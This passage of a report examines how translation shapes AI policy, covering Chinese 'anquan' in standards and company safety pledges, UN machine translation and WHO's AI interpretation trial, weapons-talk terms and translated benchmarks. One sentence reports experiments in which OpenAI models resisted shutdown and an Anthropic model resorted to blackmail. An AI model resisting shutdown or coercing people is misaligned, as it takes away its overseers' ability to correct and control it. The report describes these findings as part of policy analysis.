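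Researchers could easily test how machine translation systems handle *anquan* directly. They could run policy sentences in which the context favours "safety", "security" or neither through several systems, and have bilingual readers mark the results. The systems should do well on cybersecurity and food safety, but they would be more likely to translate AI *anquan* inconsistently, perhaps within a single document.

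### Standards with two English titles

Chinese standards have no binding choice of word either, and a standard's official English title can differ from the one foreign analysts use. The main example is a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services. Two state agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

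The Chinese title of SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains *anquan* twice, first in the name of the series (网络安全技术) and then in the name of the standard (生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, translated the first as "Cybersecurity Technology" and the second as "Basic Safety Requirements". The official English title uses "security" both times.

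CSET made the same choice when it translated a draft standard on training data, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), using "Safety Specifications" in English. It credits a translation company, Etcetera Language Group, and an editor, Ben Murphy, so people were responsible for the wording even if they used translation software.

Both translations are defensible, since "security" suits a committee that works on cybersecurity and "safety" suits requirements that deal largely with what a chatbot may tell its users. But the choice affects who reads the standard, because a researcher collecting documents on AI safety would pick up CSET's version and might well skip the official one.

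### The companies' commitments in two languages

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a voluntary pledge on AI *anquan*. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body, launched it together with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It came out in both Chinese and English. In the English text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies make six promises:

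1. to set up safety teams and manage risks;
2. to test models before release;
3. to protect data;
4. to secure hardware and software;
5. to tell the public what their models can and can't do;
6. to do research on newer risks.

The English list of signatories has a small translation problem of its own. DeepSeek, the most famous signatory, appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, so a search of the English text for "DeepSeek" would not find it. The start-up 01.AI appears as "Beijing Zero One Everything".

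In July 2025, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) succeeded the pledge and added a seventh promise, on international cooperation. CAICT published the full Chinese and English texts together. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Its name puts development first in Chinese but safety first in English. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) translates the Chinese name as "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network" and gives the English name as "China AI Safety and Development Association".

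The table follows *anquan* through the two English versions of the pledge. The Chinese is that of July 2025.

| Place | Chinese | English, December 2024 | English, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 安全承诺 | safety commitments | security and safety commitments |
| Promise 1 | 安全团队 | safety teams | security and safety teams |
| Promise 1 | 安全风险基线 | safety risk baselines | security and safety risk baselines |
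| Promise 1 | 安全治理 | safety governance | safety, security and governance |
| Promise 2 | 模型安全测试 | safety and security testing | security and safety testing |
| Promise 4 | 基础设施安全 | infrastructure security | infrastructure security |
| Promise 5 | 安全治理 | safety and security governance | safety and security governance |

The new order, with "security" first, has no basis in the Chinese, and the fifth and sixth promises still put "safety" first. Somebody decided that the English title should mention security, perhaps for accuracy or perhaps because "safety" had fallen out of favor in Washington and London by then. The change to "safety, security and governance" is a mistake, because *anquan zhili* (安全治理) means the governance of safety and security, which is one task rather than three.

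Other words in the 2025 text changed more in translation than *anquan* did:

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| 社会信任 | society's trust | the trust of the international community |
| 智能鸿沟 | the intelligence divide | the global intelligence divide |
| 符合实际需求 | that meet actual needs | realistic |
| 把控……准确性 | keep a check on the accuracy | ensuring the accuracy |
| 进行红队测试 | carry out red-team tests | rigorously test |
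| 功能 | functions | capabilities |

In the Chinese version, the companies want society to trust them, while in the English they want foreigners to. The English promises are also somewhat firmer. "Ensuring" that training data is accurate is more than keeping a check on it, and the Chinese has no equivalent of "rigorously" to describe red-team tests, which are deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses. All of these differences were already in the English version of December 2024, except the "global" divide, which is part of the new seventh promise. Neither version names a translator.

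The word "frontier" can also confuse readers. In English policy documents since 2023, "frontier AI" has meant the most capable models. The Chinese phrase in the sixth promise, 前沿领域, means cutting-edge fields, and the December 2024 English text gives agents and robots as examples. Readers may think "frontier safety and security research" means testing the largest models for weapons knowledge, which the Chinese promise doesn't specifically include.

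The sixth promise also changed in substance between December and July, and this was a policy decision rather than a translation choice. The December English mentioned bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents. The July text mentions none of these in either language and refers instead to the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

### What Singer and Colville disagree about

Five weeks after the signing, Singer (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that leading developers in China and the United States had reached a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards. His main evidence was that the Chinese pledge resembled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others had signed in May 2024 to prevent catastrophic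 risks. Both pledges cover red-teaming, disclosure of a model's limits, research on risks and the use of AI for social problems. Singer found some identical wording and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one.

The matching English wording may overstate how similar the two pledges are, because a translator who had the Seoul text at hand would naturally borrow its phrases. The use of "capabilities" for a Chinese word that means "functions" may be an example. But the Chinese text of July 2025 also contains the shared commitments to red-team tests before release, public disclosure of limits and research to help with society's problems. The titles are even closer in Chinese than in English. CAICT calls the Seoul pledge 前沿人工智能安全承诺 and its own pledge 人工智能安全承诺, and the only difference is the word for "frontier".

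Singer also said that Beijing often starts a domestic version of an idea before it joins the foreign one. He noted that China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first international summit in November 2023. CAICT's next steps fit this reading. According to Concordia AI, it asked signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by March 2025, and it cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on catastrophic risk as models for evaluating risks.

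Singer conceded an important difference. The Seoul companies promised to define thresholds of danger and plan what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese companies promised more on data, infrastructure and open-source models, but only "baselines" for risk.

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied in July 2025 that this convergence was largely imagined. He argued that one should learn what Chinese companies mean by *anquan* from the standards they have to meet. His main evidence was the national standard on generative AI, which sets out what CSET's translation calls "basic safety requirements". It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The questions have to cover 31 "main safety and security risks", in Colville's translation. The list starts with violations of "core socialist values", including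 undermining national unity and endangering national security.

In sample questions partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, for example, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standards. A company can't legally launch a public chatbot in China until it has filed the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and met the regulator's standards.

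Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work on ethnic culture. Alibaba's model named some but added official initiatives and a reminder about national unity.

The standard is strong evidence of what the state requires but weaker evidence about the pledge. A company that helps to write a rule on political content may also worry about biological weapons, and the ten companies' involvement proves only that they knew the rule. Three models' answers to one question are better evidence of compliance than of what their makers fear. Colville also slightly overstates Singer's claim by presenting it as a shared view of how to prevent catastrophic risks. Singer had called the Seoul pledge an effort against such risks, but he had also written that the Chinese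 pledge lacked the Seoul pledge's central element.

### How much of the dispute is about translation

Singer and Colville would still disagree if every English version had left *anquan* untranslated. Both work with Chinese sources, and Colville quotes the pledge's English as "AI safety and security" without calling it a mistranslation. They differ over which dangers Chinese companies test for and how much a voluntary pledge counts compared with a state standard, and only evidence about conduct can answer those questions.

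Translation matters more for readers who depend on the English. The title "AI Safety" encourages them to compare the pledge with Seoul, while "AI Security" would have encouraged comparison with censorship rules or cybersecurity law. Either title would have steered readers towards one side of the argument before they read the first promise.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI *anquan* governance, has since provided some evidence about conduct. By its count, 22 companies had signed the pledge, and 18 had published accounts of their practices in July 2025. The report describes the AIIA's own benchmark as a test of content, data and ethics, which supports Colville. For tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it uses foreign examples, namely the Frontier Model Forum, set up by American companies, and the American evaluator METR. Yet it also discusses experiments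 in which OpenAI models resisted being shut down and an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail, and treats them as a problem for Chinese industry. It discusses all of these topics as matters of *anquan*.

The second version of the TC260 framework is the strongest evidence for Singer's side. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it has more on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons than the first version, and a new appendix whose top principle is human control. TC260 also suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. But Sheehan and Singer also wrote that control of politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and was likely to remain so, which is close to Colville's main point.

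The two sides are therefore closer than their articles suggest. China's binding rules put political content first, but its non-binding texts increasingly cover catastrophic risks too. It is unclear whether the non-binding texts will shape the binding rules. TC260 has moved quickly before. It published a draft plan of standards four months after the first framework, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force.

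### Coding the documents in their original languages

Comparing two countries' policies in their original languages avoids relying on a translator's choice between "safety" and "security". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this with 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and assigned passages to categories of risk and of governance, which gave 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations. They then graded the overlap in each category as strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings.

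| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Including outside audits, registration, watermarks, evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

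The categories have definitions that don't depend on the word *anquan*. Poor reliability, for example, means that a system fails to perform as required under expected conditions over a given time. Whether a Chinese passage describes that problem doesn't depend on whether CSET or TC260 would translate *anquan* as "safety". Using the categories therefore guards against seeing agreement only because a translator's "safety" matches an American one, and against missing a shared concern because the translator chose "security".

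The findings on dangerous capabilities bear directly on the dispute between Singer and Colville. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about chemical and biological weapons in both American and Chinese documents, but it took different forms. In the American documents, the question is how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already do. CAICT's benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", together with gambling and pornography, so it tested whether the model produced forbidden text. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its generative AI requirements but removed the mention from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that Chinese evaluations concentrated more, though not exclusively, on politically sensitive content, which is largely consistent with both Singer's and Colville's positions.

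Even when reading the originals, the coders had to judge whether a passage on *anquan* was about accidents, attackers or politics, and the study has no statistical measure of how often they agreed. Two authors graded each overlap separately and settled their differences by discussion. The reference list also cites English translations of several Chinese documents, including CSET's version of the generative AI requirements, though perhaps only for readers' convenience.

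The sample is also dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, before the companies' pledge and both versions of the framework. Much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

### A change of name that Chinese can't show

English speakers also switch between "safety" and "security". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. Much of the institute's work stayed the same, but the new name suggested a different set of dangers, as a translator's choice between the two words can. The American AI Safety Institute was later renamed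 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which uses neither word.

Britain's change from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" is hard to report in Chinese, because both names are usually translated as 人工智能安全研究所. CAICT kept the two names in English within a Chinese sentence, and explained the change as a move from broad concerns to practical applications. Translation software that put both names into Chinese would most likely give the same name twice.

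## Machine translation and interpretation in United Nations negotiations

In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, whose English title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The Chinese title uses 安全、可靠和值得信赖 ("safe, reliable and trustworthy") because 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safe" and "secure". The Chinese title therefore keeps the full meaning of the English and adds the idea of reliability.

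UN translators make choices like this in every text, and many now work with AI tools, but there is no documented case in which machine translation changed the outcome of an AI negotiation. Such a case would be hard to detect because professional translators are responsible for the official versions, and a delegate who runs a draft through a chatbot before a vote leaves no public record.

The nearest thing to an example comes from UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, and does not concern AI. At a meeting of a human rights body in 2021, an expert asked why a country had introduced austerity measures during the pandemic. The expert had read the English version of a national news site, which mistranslated an expression about public health restrictions as "austerity". Finding and explaining the mistake took up a good part of a three-hour meeting. It is unknown whether a person or a machine made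 the translation.

### From an English draft to six versions

The UN's official languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The United Nations' *Official Languages* explains that a delegate in a formal meeting may speak any of the six, and that interpreters translate the speech into the other five as the delegate talks.

Most of the bargaining takes place in informal meetings, which often have no interpreters. One or two countries act as facilitators and circulate a first draft, usually in English, which delegates go through paragraph by paragraph. A diplomat who normally works in Arabic or Russian therefore has to argue over English words, and may send each new draft to a ministry where some officials read it in translation. Machine translation probably has the most influence on a negotiation at this stage, and the UN does not control how it is used.

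Once the delegates agree on a text, the UN Secretariat edits it and issues it in all six languages. Governments adopt all the versions at the same time, so translators and proofreaders work to tight deadlines. The six versions have equal legal value, according to UN Today.

Translation is especially hard when negotiators have left something vague on purpose. In 1967 the Security Council called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English doesn't specify whether this means all of the territories. The French has *des territoires occupés*, which most readers take to mean "from *the* occupied territories", and diplomats have argued about the difference ever since. French grammar made it difficult to be as vague as the English, and a translation system has no way to detect that negotiators chose the vague wording as a compromise.

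### When authentic texts differ

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention sets out which texts of a treaty are authentic and how to reconcile them. Each text the parties have authenticated has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that a particular text prevails if the texts conflict. A version in any other language counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree.

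In *LaGrand* (2001), the International Court of Justice had to reconcile the authentic English and French texts of its Statute. The United States had executed a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, although the Court had ordered a delay. The English text lets the Court indicate measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text uses *doivent être prises* ("must be taken"). The United States argued that the English wording did not make the order binding. The Court found that it couldn't settle the difference by ordinary interpretation, so it turned to the purpose of the Statute and held that its orders were binding.

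Article 33 gives no priority to the language the negotiators worked in. English still has an advantage in practice, because the ordinary methods of interpretation include looking at the drafting history, which is mostly in English. The article applies only to treaties, but lawyers compare the language versions of General Assembly resolutions in much the same way.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is authentic only in English and French, so anyone checking it for inconsistencies has one pair of texts to compare. A treaty authentic in six languages has 15 pairs, and an EU law with 24 equally authentic versions has 276.

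The drawback is that most people in the countries concerned will read a version with no legal authority. If a Ukrainian or Japanese translation of the convention omitted a "not", no one's obligations under the treaty would change, but a court or ministry that relied on the translation would get the rule wrong.

### The resolution of September 2026

The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on languages every two years. The last one before 2026 was *Multilingualism* (2024). The Assembly adopted its successor, draft A/80/L.114, by consensus on 4 September 2026. Andorra and the Dominican Republic led the negotiations and cut the text from 92 paragraphs to 41.

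The UN was running out of money at the time, mainly because governments had not paid their dues. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned them of imminent financial collapse. Slator's *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility* reported that the UN limited interpretation and document translation to save money. The UN's Geneva office had been unable to hire outside interpreters since at least early 2025.

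The UN's finance chief said "We don't have cash beyond August" in The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). One cause was a rule that made the UN return unspent money to its members even if it had never received that money. The Assembly changed the rule on 30 June, but severe problems remained, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reports that members owed more than $6.5 billion by late September.

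Andorra's ambassador summarised the resolution in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly*. The Assembly expresses deep concern that the cash shortage is hurting multilingualism and encourages the Secretary-General to use new technologies, including machine translation and AI drafting tools, "under appropriate human oversight". The negotiators' main priority was that the resolution should cost nothing, and the Secretariat confirmed in writing that this was the case. The Assembly therefore asked for human oversight without providing extra money for the people who would do it.

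The ambassador's summary seems to have changed in translation. In the English transcript, the new AI tools come with "appropriate quality control when that is necessary", so someone could decide that a document needs no quality control. OIF's *Multilinguisme aux Nations Unies*, an account by the organisation of French-speaking countries, makes quality control a requirement and applies the condition to the tools instead. The Secretary-General is to use them *lorsque cela est approprié* ("where appropriate"), which leaves room to decide that a document needs no AI.

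Neither account has legal force. Speech recognition software produced the English one, probably from an interpreter's speech, since OIF quotes the ambassador in French. The transcript gives a resolution on the Assembly's working methods two different numbers within a few sentences, and it carries a notice at the top that such transcripts are not official records.

### Efficiency and empty posts

On 24 November 2026 the UN's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, answered a question about whether AI was replacing UN staff. He said the aim was to make people more efficient, not to eliminate jobs, and that the UN used AI in analysis and translation "but always, always with a human in the loop". When pressed, he acknowledged a staff cut of about 20% the year before and said that technology had led to the elimination of posts.

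A week later, Abdellaoui (2026) quoted these answers in *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, an opinion article from Geneva. She argued that AI can displace people without anyone being fired. In the language services, posts stay empty when translators retire, recruitment shrinks, and remaining staff take on more work because managers assume technology will fill the gap. She added that productivity standards in the UN's conference department had risen, partly because managers expected gains from technology.

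Dujarric and Abdellaoui agree more than they seem to, since both accept that posts have been lost. Abdellaoui's point about productivity standards is the important one for accuracy, because "a human in the loop" can mean very different amounts of checking. A translator with seven hours a day to check 2,000 words of machine output would have nearly 13 seconds per word, including time to read the source text. With 6,000 words, she would have about four. At that speed she would probably still notice clumsy sentences, but she would be more likely to miss a fluent mistranslation.

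The UN might well have left translators' jobs unfilled even if machine translation hadn't improved. Before the recent surge in AI tools at the Secretariat, the UN circulated a French draft of the 2024 resolution that already noted with concern that the cash crisis was affecting recruitment to vacant language posts. Guterres's budget proposal for 2027 is 1.2% below the 2026 budget and would abolish or downgrade more posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

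Some UN bodies already publish machine translations without always checking them. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, uses AI to translate web pages from English into Spanish and French, according to its *Use of artificial intelligence on this website*. UNCTAD labels the translations, doesn't guarantee their accuracy, and treats only the English as official. This is an honest arrangement for a web page, but it would not be acceptable for a resolution, because it would give the UN's five other official languages a lower status than English.

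### The WHO trial of AI interpretation

Interpretation, the translation of speech, is harder for software than translating documents. The most detailed public test in the six UN languages appears in *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*, by the interpretation team at the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The American Translators Association hosts the report on its website, but slides from CIOL (2026), a British professional body for linguists, also attribute the trial to WHO. The report is undated but refers to internal guidance from 2025.

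WHO departments short of money had asked whether AI could interpret at their meetings. The team looked for commercial services that covered all six languages and needed no human interpreter. It excluded Interprefy, which the World Trade Organization had recently assessed. That left two, KUDO and Wordly, and only Wordly agreed to a test.

Wordly's system turns speech into text, translates the text by machine, and reads out the result in a synthetic voice. An error in the first step passes through the other two. The United Nations published an automatic transcript of a Secretariat briefing in May 2025 in which "the UN80 Initiative", a reform programme, became "the UNHCR Initiative", after the UN's refugee agency. A system translating that sentence into five languages would produce a fluent statement about refugees in each.

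The team chose 18 real speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three in each of six languages, averaging just under three minutes. It picked speeches with strong accents, figures, acronyms, cultural references and hurried speakers. Wordly interpreted each speech into the other five languages, which gave 90 interpretations. For 12 of the speeches, the testers told the system which language it would hear. The other six ran as a series, and the system had to recognise each change of language itself.

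WHO language staff, with one current and one former interpreting teacher from the University of Geneva, divided each speech into segments of a sentence or two. A good segment scored 1, a poor one 0.5 and an unacceptable one 0. The graders converted the total into a percentage and set the pass mark at 75%. They scored content, and counted bad grammar or pronunciation only when it changed the meaning. They also listed "reputational risks", meaning errors that could expose a speaker to ridicule, damage WHO or cause a diplomatic problem. One such error was enough to fail an interpretation.

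The average score was 46%, about what a speech would get if nearly every segment were poor. Scores ranged from 5% to 83%. Only one interpretation, of an Australian speech into French, passed the 75% mark, and it still contained a reputational risk.

| Language | Average score, from this language | Average score, into this language | Reputational risks, into this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 49% | 42% | 41 |
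| Chinese | 45% | 40% | 35 |
| English | 54% | 51% | 46 |
| French | 36% | 50% | 40 |
| Russian | 41% | 45% | 32 |
| Spanish | 48% | 45% | 34 |

English did best on content but had the most reputational risks. Scores varied more between individual speeches than between languages. Spain's speech was the fastest, at 185 words a minute, and scored between 57% and 73%. Uzbekistan's was slower, at 123 words a minute, but scored between 13% and 22%. Because each language had three speeches, the low average for French may reflect difficult speeches more than the language itself.

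Names caused many of the worst errors. Brunei Darussalam became "the brunette Russel" in translation from Chinese into Arabic, and Greece became "Chris". A Bangladeshi speaker ended with the national slogan "Joy Bangla", which the system mistook for the name of the meeting's chair. When Spain's speaker mentioned terrorist attacks by Hamas, the Arabic audio had a meaningless word in place of "Hamas", and the written transcript had "the United States".

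Other errors were harder to notice. An Arabic speaker said that maternal mortality had fallen "by about 70%", but the French and Russian versions had it falling "to about 70%". If a country had started with 400 deaths per 100,000 births, the speaker would have meant that 120 remained, but listeners would have understood 280. In another speech, the system translated "hepatitis" as "Ebola". At times it ran more than 32 seconds behind the speaker, while a human interpreter is usually no more than five seconds behind. As a result, it sometimes missed the last sentences.

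WHO concluded that AI interpretation was "still at an experimental stage" and unfit for meetings with outsiders. Staff could use it among themselves, preferably with someone present who understood the languages.

That verdict was reasonable for the system WHO tested, but the scores should be read with some caution. The team didn't score human interpreters on the same speeches, so it isn't clear how far 46% falls below a human score. The graders knew they were marking a machine, and the report gives no measure of how closely they agreed. In a few cases they relied on an English translation because no grader knew both languages. For one Chinese speech, they judged only whether the output was comprehensible.

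Matsushita's *Understanding AI interpreting in context* compared a machine with human interpreters. Fifty-six journalists heard a press conference about climate change, one group through professional interpreters and the other through KUDO's AI. On a comprehension test, the group with interpreters averaged 4.5 out of 10 and the group with AI averaged 3.7. Since even the interpreters' listeners missed more than half of the answers, people listening to a machine that scored badly on WHO's scale might be less far behind them than 46% suggests. However, an average can hide a single error serious enough to start a diplomatic dispute.

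### Interested parties and newer tests

Nearly everyone who has published on AI interpretation has a stake in it. WHO's graders were judging a product that might replace their colleagues, and the association that hosts their report represents translators. UN Today's *Brave new booth* accuses technology executives of frightening the public with predictions of mass layoffs and calls fully automated interpreting science fiction.

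Mitchell (2026), in *Wordly survey says AI translation beats interpreters*, reported the results of Wordly's own survey of 205 people who organise multilingual events in the United States and Britain. 66% thought AI translation and captions were better than human interpreters, and 25% preferred the interpreters. Event organisers can judge price and convenience, but few of them can judge accuracy, such as whether the Arabic channel has named the right country.

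WHO's examples are the strongest evidence here, despite the team's interest in the result, because a reader can judge whether "the brunette Russel" is acceptable without trusting the person who recorded it.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, has run more recent tests. ITU's *Report on the Challenges and Opportunities of the Use of AI-Powered Interpretation* (2025) found the technology insufficient for negotiations, and vendors had not supplied an objective evaluation of its quality. In January 2026 the agency tried AI captions and interpretation live at a meeting of its working group on languages. Delegates noticed an improvement but still thought the quality too low for formal meetings or technical vocabulary, according to ITU's *Report on the Outcomes of the 17th Meeting* (2026).

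Delegates have less reason than interpreters to defend interpreters' jobs, so their opinion is useful, but it doesn't measure quality directly. WHO meant its trial to be a baseline for later comparisons, and nobody seems to have published a repeat in all six languages. Speech and translation models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so WHO's figures probably understate how well the best systems of late 2026 perform, though only a new test could show by how much.

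### "Human control" in the weapons talks

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Experts have two years to draw up a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments haven't decided whether the text will be legally binding.

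That decision also affects translation. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which is authentic in all six UN languages. A new protocol would very probably be too, and Article 33 would then apply to any differences between the language versions. It would not apply to non-binding principles, so each government could follow the version it preferred with less risk of being contradicted.

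Much of the argument so far has been about "human control". Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from its own military policy and is easier to satisfy.

No agreed rule exists in any language yet, so the table compares the usual equivalents of "human control", the terms the drafters are likely to start from.

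| Language | Usual term | Other everyday meanings of the word for "control" |
|---|---|---|
| French | *contrôle humain* | Checking, inspection |
| Spanish | *control humano* | Checking, inspection |
| Russian | контроль со стороны человека | Checking, monitoring (operating a machine is usually управление) |
| Chinese | 人类控制 | Commanding, restraining |
| Arabic | السيطرة البشرية or التحكم البشري | Domination (the first term); operating or steering (the second) |

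Suppose a soldier watches a drone pick targets and has ten seconds to cancel each attack. The Russian term arguably fits because she is checking the machine, but a reader of the Chinese text might conclude that nobody is in control because she isn't directing it. Diplomats who have spent years on the subject know what the others mean by the word, but military lawyers who have to apply the rule ten years later may not.

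Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, which the French version calls *contrôle humain*. The same French phrase can therefore mean control of a weapon or oversight of recruitment software. EU law is standard training material for translation systems, so a machine could plausibly translate a French delegate's call for human control as a call for human oversight, which is a weaker demand. French does have a separate term for oversight, *supervision humaine*, which OIF used in the September resolution.

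"Meaningful" is also hard to translate. The usual French and Spanish words, *significatif* and *significativo*, tend to be translated back into English as "significant". "Significant human control" sounds like it refers to the amount of control, but the campaigners who chose "meaningful" wanted to rule out cases where a person presses a button without understanding the situation.

Nobody has shown that machine translation has caused either of these shifts in the weapons talks. The drafters could reduce the risk by stating what the person must be able to do, such as approve each target, limit the area and duration of an attack, or call it off. A translator could still mistranslate "approve each target", but another delegation could point to the mistake and have it corrected.

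## How translation errors distort benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. Researchers need the same questions in both languages to find out whether a model does as well in Estonian as in English. Software can translate thousands of questions cheaply, but the score on the translated questions then depends on the translation as well as the model.

Translated tests are common, though they may not be the majority. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), which covers benchmarks from 2021 to 2024, attributes 13.2% of them to human translation, 8.8% to Google Translate, 5.0% to OpenAI's GPT models and 1.9% to DeepL, for a total of 28.9%. But a test that asks the same questions in 20 languages must be translated into at least 19 of them, so comparisons between languages rely on translation far more than these percentages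 suggest.

### One question in Slovene

MMLU, a large set of exam questions, includes a part on moral judgement. Each question in that part describes two situations and asks whether the narrator did something wrong in each. The four options are the possible combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". Thellmann and colleagues found a moral "wrong" translated into French as *faux* ("false"). They also give an example in which DeepL's Slovene translation made two of the options indistinguishable.

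| Option | English | Slovene | Slovene, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not wrong, Wrong | *Ni napačno, ni napačno* | Not wrong, not wrong |
| 4 | Not wrong, Not wrong | *Ni napačno, ni napačno* | Not wrong, not wrong |

Suppose the answer in the key is 4. A model that reads Slovene perfectly and judges both situations correctly will find two identical right answers, but the scoring program accepts only one. If the model picks between them at random, its expected score on the question falls from 1 to 0.5. If the answer in the key is 3, none of the options gives the right answer, and the model can get the point only by luck.

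The same fault can raise a weaker model's score. If the answer key lists 3 and the model mistakenly treats the narrator as blameless in both situations, it will get the question wrong in English but have an even chance of getting it right in Slovene.

Other errors in the collection change the facts of a question. In a French medical question, a 14-year-old boy with breast growth becomes a female patient, which points to a different diagnosis. In a Danish legal question, 200 acres becomes 200 hectares halfway through. Some errors probably don't affect the score. In an Estonian arithmetic problem, a department store hires 60 people to play ghosts instead of Santa's elves, but the number of people is still correct.

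Machine translation can also make a test easier. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, warn about "translationese", translated text that keeps the patterns of the source language. A model trained mostly on English may handle such sentences better than the ones a native speaker would write, and its score would then overstate how well it would do with real users.

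### Nine translators and five automatic checkers

The Slovene question comes from EU20, a collection of five English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. To assess the translations, Thellmann and colleagues chose 25 items in each of nine languages: Danish, Estonian, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Romanian and Slovene. One professional translator or linguist per language marked the errors under a simplified form of the MQM scheme and wrote a corrected version. They marked about six errors per item on average.

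Four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a version of COMET that also marks errors, then did the same task. The table shows how closely they agreed with the professionals. F1 combines two shares: the share of the errors the professionals marked that a system also found, and the share of the system's marks that matched theirs. A perfect score is 1.

| System | Professionals' errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
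| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 32% | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 0.13 |

Even the best system missed more than half of the errors, although newer models may do better. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovene, but with 25 items and one translator per language, these differences may reflect the translators as much as the model. It is also unclear how well a second professional would have done, since human annotators often disagree about errors.

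Part of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. In a separate test on 1,407 sentences with one known error each, Mistral Large's F1 for errors of meaning rose from 0.34 to 0.60 when the scoring allowed up to three extra tokens on either side.

GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.95 on the simpler question of whether an item contained any error. But items averaged six errors each, so nearly every item probably had at least one, and a program that flagged everything might have scored about as well. The five automatic systems agreed with one another on this question hardly more often than chance.

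### How much of the drop comes from translation

Thellmann and colleagues next estimated how much the errors lowered scores. They took 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). For eight models, all well behind the leaders of late 2026, they recorded whether the model had solved each item in translation and in English. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability:

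P(correct in translation) = σ(a·T + b·S + c·E + controls)

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error. S is 1 if the English original has a fault, such as "terrestrial plants" in a question about planets. E is 1 if the model solved the English version. The controls account for differences between languages, benchmarks and models, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

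The professionals marked errors in far too few items for the regression, so its error marks came from the four language models, one at a time. Only GPT-5.2 marked the faults in the English. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the chance of a correct answer.

| | All items | Only items the model solved in English |
|---|---|---|
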